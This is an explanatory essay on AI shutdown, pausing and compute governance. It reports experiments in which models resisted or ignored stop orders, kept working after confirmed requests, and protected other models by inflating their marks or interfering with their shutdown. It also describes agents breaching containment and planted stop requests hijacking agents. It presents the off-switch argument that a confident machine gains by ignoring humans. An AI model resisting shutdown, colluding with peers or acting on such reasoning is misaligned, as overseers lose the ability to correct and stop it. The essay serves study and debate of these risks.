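A machine might choose to accept a shutdown because people know something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this reason is strong enough.

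In the game, a machine has a plan that is worth U to a human. It wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what U is. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The machine's gain from waiting is

gain = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the machine's beliefs and π(U) is the probability that the human lets a plan of value U proceed. A perfectly rational human allows every good plan and stops every bad one. The gain is then never negative, for the same reason that option value is never negative: the human's choice gives the machine useful news. It is positive whenever the machine thinks that the plan could be either good or bad.

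Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −10, and the machine is 60 per cent sure that it is good. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a human who never makes mistakes is worth 6, a gain of 4, because the human allows the good plan and stops the bad one. The table shows how this gain changes with the machine's confidence and the human's error rate.

| Machine's confidence that the plan is good | Human never wrong | Human wrong 5% of the time | Human wrong 20% of the time |
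|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 99% | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

If the gain is negative, ignoring the human would, by the machine's estimate, serve them better. In this example, the machine should wait only if the human is wrong less often than it would be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Only the car can work out what it should do, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

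The danger is a machine that is confident and mistaken. If it assigns a 99 per cent probability to a harmful plan being good, and estimates that people err 5 per cent of the time, it will go ahead rather than wait. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −10, the same machine would gain 8.9 by waiting, but it would wait only if its estimates allowed for a harm that large.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs the machine might hold and any pattern of human irrationality. The first paper had assumed a bell curve for the machine's beliefs and a particular pattern of human mistakes, assumptions the 2017 paper calls unrealistic. The 2017 paper finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

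The game is better as a guide to design than as a forecast, because nobody builds a language model with an explicit estimate of how unsure it is about what humans want. The game also assumes that the machine wants what is best for the human, which is the hardest part to achieve.

Other designs are meant to remove an agent's reason to resist being stopped. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter existence. In one small game, an agent has two moves but can gain three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent always presses it and collects both coins on the board. An agent trained to be neutral about how long it exists presses it only half the time, so it collects less on average. Thorstad calls the lost performance a "safety tax" and notes that it grows without limit as the extra time becomes more valuable.

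Conitzer explores giving a system the main goal of being switched off, with useful work as a secondary goal. The builders would put its off switch behind a barrier that only a dangerously capable system could cross, so a system that became that capable would shut itself down. He warns that people might defeat this safeguard by strengthening the barrier and turning the system back on.

### What language models do when told to stop

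In the best-known shutdown experiment, researchers at the nonprofit Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad's account of the published study, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the instructions told the models to allow a shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over all other instructions reduced its resistance to 2 per cent.

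A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 trials. When warned in advance that it must allow a shutdown, it complied in 84 per cent. When the instructions stated clearly that the shutdown came first and how to carry it out, it complied every time, even when told that a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully with the clearer instructions.

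Google DeepMind concluded that the experiment gave little evidence of a survival drive and more evidence that unclear instructions can cause harm that neither the user nor the model intended. Palisade's researchers agree that the models were mostly trying to finish the task. One critic replied in the comments that this is the worry, because a system that works out that staying on helps with its task is following the coffee machine's logic. The critic argued that clear instructions had overridden that logic in one case, but that developers cannot write an instruction for every harmful action that might help with a task. One of the investigators answered that the experiment showed only that the models were trying to finish a particular task, not that they had a general tendency to preserve themselves.

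This dispute over motive matters less for stopping a system than for predicting what happens next. An agent that ignores a stop order is still running, even if it is only trying to finish its work. A clearer order can easily fix a misunderstanding, but a general drive would get stronger as models learned to pursue longer tasks.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested newer models in more realistic settings. They took recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and observed what each model did next. They tested seven models on 150 tasks and sessions, using six wordings of the request and inserting it at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. In the main tests, a model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator.

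Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on software bugs, 3.6 per cent of those on command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent of those using recorded sessions with real developers. The table gives results for the command-line tasks. The last column shows how often a model wrongly stopped when the request was planted in a file or other data it was reading, where anyone might have put it.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Wrongly stopped for a planted request |
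|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model can't verify who sent an unsigned stop request, so some of the failures in the middle column may be sensible caution. Claude Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of unsigned requests but obeyed every signed one. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped no matter who asked, which would let an attacker shut down a hospital's agents with a line of text. Stop requests therefore need proof of who sent them.

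In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that they wanted to finish or submit their work first. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that included an instruction to stop as a reason to hurry. On the software and command-line tasks, most of the models that failed to stop carried on working without refusing, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would miss them.

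These rates are much lower than Palisade's, and Grok 4.6 did far better than Grok 4 had. But the two experiments differ too much to prove a trend, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Nothing important was at stake in either experiment, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Biyani and colleagues found that the real developer sessions were harder to recognise as tests than the standard tasks. Even in those sessions, Qwen failed to stop 18 per cent of the time when told plainly to stop now.

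A model may also protect another model. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports on experiments at two University of California campuses, in which seven models each had a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven sometimes protected the other model. Several gave it better marks than it deserved, and Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had worked well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do the task and argued for an appeals process.

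Dawn Song, who led the research, said her team does not know why this happens. The models may have been playing a role or applying lessons about avoiding harm too broadly. Google DeepMind had earlier found that models rarely schemed to save themselves unless their prompts stressed the importance of a goal, but Song said her team's prompts did not. The scenarios involved a fictional company, so the rates may differ in real work. The findings still matter for the first step in stopping a system, because AI companies use models to monitor other models.

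### Copies and dependence

Control Room works because every job needs permission from OpenAI's own servers to run, but a copy of the model's weights on someone else's computers can run without it. Once copies spread, people have to find and stop each one. If there were 20 copies and a 95 per cent chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping them all would be only 36 per cent.

One proposal is to build chips that run only with a valid licence, which would also allow copies of an AI system to be stopped. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need strengthening against determined attempts to bypass it. In the talk *Building an Off Switch for AI*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield suggests a register of AI models and a law against buying, selling or giving away unregistered ones. Removing a model from the register would leave it without legal customers and discourage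 investment in it. Hadfield accepts that a black market would remain, and removal from the register would not stop a copy already running in secret.

Dependence on an AI system makes stopping it harder to justify, even when the shutdown mechanism works perfectly. Suppose a system would do 1,000 units of harm if it has become dangerous and is left running. If switching it off would do 10 units of harm through lost service, stopping is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 1 per cent. If hospitals and banks have come to rely on the system and switching it off would do 300 units of harm, the probability has to exceed 30 per cent. The people in charge would then be right to ignore some warnings that they should have acted on earlier. Conitzer worries about this happening with a system that behaves well for a long time and becomes very useful. Keeping a working alternative, such as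 an older model or trained staff, reduces the harm from a shutdown and so makes the off switch more usable.

### Whether well-aligned systems need a stop

Some people argue that oversight without a working way to stop the system is not control, because a company that can watch a system do harm but can't halt it has only a record of the harm. This is true for the system that is running, but the company can still use that record to warn the victims and correct the next model.

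One reply is that there is less need for a way to stop a well-aligned system. The off-switch game partly supports this, since a machine that knows exactly what people want gains nothing by waiting for their approval. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that such a machine might still lack a fact that people have, and so choose an action that those people know would be disastrous. With the figures from the earlier brake example, a developer would need to be about 99 per cent sure that its system was safe before going without a way to stop it.

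The evidence on today's models doesn't support that much confidence. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues that severe hidden misalignment in its models is very unlikely and that the company would probably catch much of what remained. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes or if their abilities change suddenly as they grow.

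METR reviewed that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

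The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. If the reviewers are right, the risk will not stay low as models become more capable unless methods for detecting misalignment also improve.

Relying on alignment instead of a stop has a further problem. A language model shuts down on request because of its training, so if that training has failed in a way nobody has noticed, the model may also fail to shut down when asked. A stop that works whether or not the model complies is most valuable in that case.

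## What one company can pause on its own

Controls such as Control Room stop a model that is already running. A company can also hold back its next model, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic did this for weeks without waiting for rivals to join.

### Spending a lead or dropping out

In Carlsmith's terms, a company "burns a lead" if it slows down without letting anyone overtake it, and "drops out of the race" if it lets its rivals pass. American frontier companies rarely lead each other by more than a few months, or Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months, according to a passage by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

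A company that pauses alone can delay the first dangerous system by no more than its lead, unless its rivals also slow down or depend on its work for their own progress. If a company three months ahead of its nearest American rival pauses for six months, the rival builds the same system first, three months later than the leader would have. The extra three months of waiting may make the leader's own system safer, but they don't delay the danger from the rival's.

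An agreement among the American companies would give them more time. If the nearest Chinese model were nine months behind, they could all spend those nine months on safety.

A company may also have a smaller lead than it thinks, because it can't see its rivals' unreleased models. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic would probably have less than a month of lead left by the time it had built the most capable AI it thought it could control. The pauses Bostrom considers best at that stage usually last from a few months to a few years. If someone steals the weights of the leader's best model, the lead disappears at once, so a company that plans to pause later has a strong reason to improve its security now.

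Dropping out has no such time limit, but the company gives up much of its influence. It loses revenue that would have paid for computing, and it can no longer study the most capable models unless a rival gives it access. Amodei also believes that a careful company at the front makes the others more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

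Amodei concedes that this still works, though less well, for a company that is not in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz emphasises both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that a leader that draws its rivals towards better safety practices also draws them towards superintelligence, which is a bad trade-off if even the best company's practices are inadequate.

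### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models on research tasks that let them run code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a limited and more secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes early evidence that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might be able to hack at the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, its written policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that this was possible.

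The company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores. The tasks can involve tools and network access, so a capable model can do damage before it is released.

During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the barriers around its research systems, had testers attack them, and extended its monitoring. It had previously focused on monitoring internal use of frontier models and the largest training runs, and had missed some other training that used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model, and every use of Astra with tools. According to Fortune (2026), Pachocki said OpenAI had also designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn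 to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

Some work stopped for longer than two weeks. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, and so was a significant amount of other work on Astra that it had not yet moved to more secure systems. It moved safety research first. OpenAI said it would use smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment before starting the large one, but it did not specify in the announcement what evidence would be enough.

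A month later, OpenAI had to pause again. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company has since cut off live internet access and now has its strongest models continually test the containment. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

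These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop valuable work on its own authority, but weaker evidence that it would do so before an accident, since each pause followed an incident. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, which is shorter than a lead of a few months, so they don't show whether the company would keep waiting while a rival overtook it.

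### Amodei's September plan

In September, Amodei called for a slower pace for two reasons. He thought progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI was getting better at building its successors, and the Hugging Face attack worried him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no more misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

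Amodei had dismissed the 2023 call for a pause because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show these behaviours, and researchers can learn from them. Amodei believes that if companies spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

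His plan has three steps. First, a company would bring in "embedded evaluators", outside investigators from a group such as METR with roughly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Some banks already have government supervisors working alongside their staff in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and has since begun working with evaluators.

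Frontier companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is one likely obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back products can look like a cartel. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

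Embedding evaluators is the only step a single company can take on its own, but it makes the other steps easier. These evaluators can see whether the company's data centres are training a new model, so rivals have more reason to believe that it is holding back. However, evaluators cannot force the company to hold back, and a company that admits them voluntarily can presumably send them away.

### The November proposals

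In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei argues that the risk of an AI disaster depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology, so he rejects the comparison to a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. He still calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. If Anthropic no longer believed safe AI was possible, he writes, it would stop.

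He proposes five principles for American legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out mandatory tests.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.
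5. The government would pace the frontier of AI more generally.

The government could also block a model's release, or even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for this, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Amodei prefers to pace development by blocking models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Eli Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

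The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei chose this rule because recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Companies have used AI for years to make calculations on their chips more efficient, and he sees no reason to ban that.

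Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait on its own, as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei said the period might get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January.

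During the delay, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number means little unless we know how serious the issues were, but it shows that the company had work to do that didn't need a new model. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic also paused before any accident had happened.

### What a waiting period slows

While a company waits, its researchers keep working with help from the previous model. The company can still sell the new model, test it, or use it for safety research. It loses only the extra research speed the new model would have provided.

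If w is the length of the wait, and s is the speed of research with each model's help, then

delay = w × (1 − s_old / s_new)

For example, if the new model would make research 50 per cent faster, a 14-day wait sets the company back by about five days. The table gives the delay for each new model.

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
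|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A waiting period therefore slows ordinary progress only a little, but it has a much larger effect on a runaway process in which every model is far better at research than the last. That suits Amodei's purpose. It also gives evaluators time to test a model before it starts work on its successor, which may matter more than the delay itself.

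The formula treats each model separately and ignores limits such as a shortage of chips. Lifland has a fuller model of AI progress. His group's earlier *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level arrives, and he judges Amodei's measures by how long they would delay that arrival. These are his median estimates.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
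|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer wait assume it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. In practice, a company might release a series of small updates and say that none was significantly more capable than the one before. He also stresses that these numbers are very uncertain.

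In Lifland's model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial" in a race where companies are a few months apart. Both can be right, because a late product can lose a company customers even if the research behind it is almost on schedule. Lifland's figure also leaves out the value of better security, which could prevent a thief from handing the model to someone less careful.

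None of these measures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and safety work halves it every year. Four extra weeks would lower it by about one percentage point, and two extra years would lower it by 15. If safety work removes only a tenth of the risk each year, four extra weeks would lower it by less than a fifth of a point.

### Whether Anthropic should do more alone

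The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, Anthropic will no longer be able to stop it after six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He considers this optimistic because it assumes no progress during the waits and as many as six generations left. If each model made research 50 per cent faster than the last, the formula above would give 28 days.

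Amodei has called the wait a small first step and wants a much longer one for everybody. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait until its competitors do. In his view, someone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay it. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down when the only safe option is to stop.

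Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) warns that recursive self-improvement, though not inevitable, could arrive before most institutions are ready. According to EM360Tech, the report doesn't ask any one laboratory to stop by itself, and says that a meaningful slowdown would have to involve several of them. If Anthropic paused alone, it could delay the first dangerous system by at most the length of its lead over other laboratories. If several companies agreed to pause but nobody could check whether they had, those that kept the agreement would fall behind any that cheated. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* notes that the massive computing infrastructure behind frontier AI complicates monitoring and enforcement.

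This reply is a good argument against one company waiting very long on its own, but it doesn't justify 14 days in particular. A company with a two-month lead could wait somewhat longer and still be ahead. By Lifland's estimates, a 60-day wait before AI research is fully automated sets a company back roughly two months, so it would use up about all of that lead.

The report's evidence is also weaker than it looks. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in it that Claude produced more than 80 per cent of the code going into Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. But eight times as much code does not mean progress is eight times as fast. METR estimated in November that AI progress had sped up about twofold.

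The timing made some people suspicious of Anthropic's motives. Fortune (2026) pointed out in June that the company was urging an industry-wide slowdown just as it prepared to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Warnings about AI's growing power can attract investors, and a slowdown that binds every company can protect the one that is ahead. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse the company of hype and of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to suit itself.

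Amodei's November measures are harder to explain this way, since they bind only Anthropic. The company has also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) noted that the share sale was over by then. The Straits Times suggested that pressure from investors partly explains why Anthropic chose 14 days when Amodei recommends at least 60. The shares were up about 8 per cent on the morning the essay came out. Shares move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not expect the delay to be ruinous.

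Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and no company or country has a lead that long. This objection doesn't depend on motives. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international deal.

### The dispute over stopping unilaterally

In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander criticised a position he named "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". According to Alexander, as quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its supporters believe that a company that takes misalignment seriously must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. They also believe that employees who share the concern should resign, including those who work on safety, and that a concerned country should ban or heavily restrict AI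 progress whatever other countries do.

Alexander would prefer that governments and companies agree on a global pause. But he thinks they probably won't, and that much of humanity's chance of survival therefore lies in a fallback he calls "Plan C". As Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes it, the safety-minded companies build as large a lead as they can. At the brink of dangerous superintelligence, they pause together to concentrate on making one AI safe, then release it at the last moment before the others catch up. Alexander objects that SURA removes the careful companies and their careful staff from the race, which ruins Plan C to improve the odds of a global pause. He doubts that it even improves those odds.

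The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agreed with him. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argued that if the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up, and nobody would have a large enough lead to take expensive precautions later. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years, which would make a pause today badly timed. Mechanize, which was hiring software engineers, sponsored the post, though he says his views are independent of the sponsorship.

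Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause is the best outcome and that the world as a whole should prepare in case it fails. He disputes how much the campaign for stopping harms those preparations. He writes that extreme versions of the campaign could hurt them, but he expects that reasonable ones would probably help. He also puts the burden of proof on the other side, arguing that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue.

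Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He draws on Alexander's own essays from the 2010s, which urged people to prefer methods that work better for those who are in the right, such as logical debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Racing ahead so that the good side wins has the same flaw as violence, because everyone who believes they are the good side can do it. Buterin therefore sees little practical difference between Plan C and the cruder nationalism of people who want America to dominate AI.

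Alexander answered that he favours bargaining too. In the reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. He accepts Buterin's point that those companies might fail to agree on one.

A company could also stop alone in a way that Alexander's definition leaves out. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a frontier company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody follows. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. Irving argues that a promise to pause if others do, which Alexander might favor instead, isn't necessarily easier to obtain, because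 the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, and companies seldom do that.

### What they disagree about in fact

The disagreement is over how much a careful company would raise the chance of a global pause by stopping on its own. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a global pause would give a 95 per cent chance of a good outcome, and that the chance of a pause is 10 per cent if the company stays in the race. Without a pause, the chance of a good outcome is 60 per cent if the company stays and 40 per cent if it stops. The overall chance of a good outcome if it stays is then 63.5 per cent. Stopping permanently would be better only if it raised the chance of a global pause from 10 per cent to at least 43 per cent.

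If the careful company's presence adds 5 points instead of 20, stopping has to raise the chance of a global pause to only 18 per cent. Irving's conditional version also lowers the threshold. If the company loses some of its lead in a failed pause, and this reduces the chance of a good outcome from 60 to 55 per cent, the threshold is 21 per cent.

How much a careful company helps by staying in the race depends mostly on how hard alignment is. It could help a great deal if ordinary diligence is enough, but if alignment is nearly hopeless during a race, the company will probably fail too and help little. Mowshowitz is unsure which is true and respects those who hold the more pessimistic view. Amodei's confidence that people can make the risk very small is an argument for staying, but METR's review of Anthropic's safety case gives that confidence only limited support.

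They also disagree about whether the careful company speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks it does, and that this wastes time safety researchers need. Amodei admits that a leader accelerates the field, which supports Mowshowitz's view, but nobody in the dispute has measured how large the effect is. If it were large enough, a company that left the race would also slow the remaining companies, and pausing alone could gain more time than the length of its lead.

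Mowshowitz and Alexander disagree about whether resignations make a global pause more likely. Mowshowitz thinks people who quit and raise the alarm obviously have an effect, while Alexander doubts that SURA helps. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July raised the alarm without quitting, and Amodei adopted their phrase two months later. This shows that insiders can be heard, but not whether they would have achieved more by leaving.

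Plan C also requires the careful companies to recognise the brink, stop there, and still be ahead of their rivals. OpenAI has shown that it can stop for two weeks after an accident, and Anthropic has shown that it can postpone a training run for six weeks without one. The plan requires a harder pause, lasting months, when the system is most valuable and rivals are closest. If CA23 is right that the companies' lead would be less than a month by then, they would have to reach an agreement with their rivals anyway.

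## What governments would need to halt AI development

A government can order every company in its territory to stop at the same time, so none of them has to fear that a domestic rival will carry on. To check that companies obey, officials must be able to see who is training what. If the halt covers several countries, they must be able to see this in laboratories abroad too. Most plans for a halt therefore start with computer chips.

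### Why most plans start with chips

To build a frontier model, a developer needs data, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns) and compute. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm for almost nothing and send it across a border in seconds, but compute requires chips, which have to be manufactured, shipped and installed somewhere.

Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. It produces about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. One German company, Carl Zeiss, supplies the optics. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a MIRI paper (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), counts only dozens of factories able to make advanced AI chips.

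Training frontier models also takes a great many chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute used to train the leading models grew about 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years. A data centre large enough for this training can use as much electricity as a city, and its buildings and power lines are visible from space.

Chips will get harder to control as they spread. Barnett and colleagues cite 2025 forecasts that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Inspectors would later have to find every chip that was sold before tracking began.

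### From counting chips to enforcing a limit

Governments would first have to find the chips by asking manufacturers and distributors where they had sent them, including in past years. Owners would then have to move large collections of chips into registered data centres, where inspectors could check the inventory in person and monitor it with tamper-resistant cameras between visits.

Sellers may not know where their chips end up. In December 2026, Jensen Huang told Congress he had not known of any diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned his earlier statement that he had counted every chip Nvidia shipped there (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

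Inspectors also need to know how the chips are being used. They could take measurements from outside the machines to work out whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. They could limit the speed of the connections between chips, because large training runs depend on chips exchanging data quickly. Future chips might report their location or run only with a licence.

Next, governments need a limit to enforce. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two figures that often appear in proposals, 10^25 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a data centre. At full speed, a data centre of that size would reach the training limit in about 28 hours. One with a hundredth of its capacity would take less than four months, so governments would need to limit each run as well as the size of data centres.

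Developers can also produce more dangerous AI without training a new model from scratch, by giving an existing model further training (post-training) or running many copies of it to do research. A ban on new training runs would not restrict the use of a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett and colleagues treat training, post-training and inference (running finished models) as three activities that governments may need to restrict separately.

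Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the last step, enforcement, to tax collection, where employers withhold most of the money in advance and auditors look for what is missing. Chip licences and built-in caps would prevent most violations, and regulators would fine violators or seize their chips. A treaty would also have to settle what happens when a government breaks the rules. One proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), relies on states threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

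Barnett and colleagues grade 35 measures by how ready the technology is. The table gives the main ones.

| Task | No technical obstacle | Needs significant work | No working prototype in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | Moving chips into registered data centres | Chips that report their location |
| Controlling production | Spotting new factories, confirming that factories have closed | Restricting equipment and materials, inspecting factories | Checking that new chips contain the agreed controls |
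| Monitoring use | Limits on training compute, controls at data centres | Limits based on a model's abilities, chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Controls inside chips, reliable monitoring software, limits on home computers |
| Watching developers | Mandatory reports, outside tests, protection for whistleblowers, espionage | Resident auditors, safety inspections | AI systems that act as auditors |
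| Containing models | Restricting access and open release | Protecting weights and research secrets from theft | Models that run only on certain hardware or that nobody can retrain |
| Controlling research | Tracking leading researchers, instructing AI models not to help | Defining and banning dangerous research, monitoring researchers' work | |

The first column lists measures governments could start now, only some of which exist. The European Union already applies extra scrutiny to models above a compute threshold, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. But no international body inspects data centres.

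The paper gives no dates for the second column. With enough money and political support, a government could plausibly register its large data centres and place auditors in companies within a year or two. Anthropic has already begun working with resident evaluators. Protecting model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service could take longer.

The measures in the last column are still largely speculative, although versions of licensed chips now exist, as Axios reported. These measures would benefit rival countries most, because a chip that could prove what it was being used for would reduce the need for foreign inspectors inside sensitive buildings. Barnett and colleagues find that most plans for a halt depend on at least some technology that is still speculative.

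### Three designs

MIRI's off switch would apply to the most powerful general AI systems, not to all AI. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it would let governments impose strict limits on those systems, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

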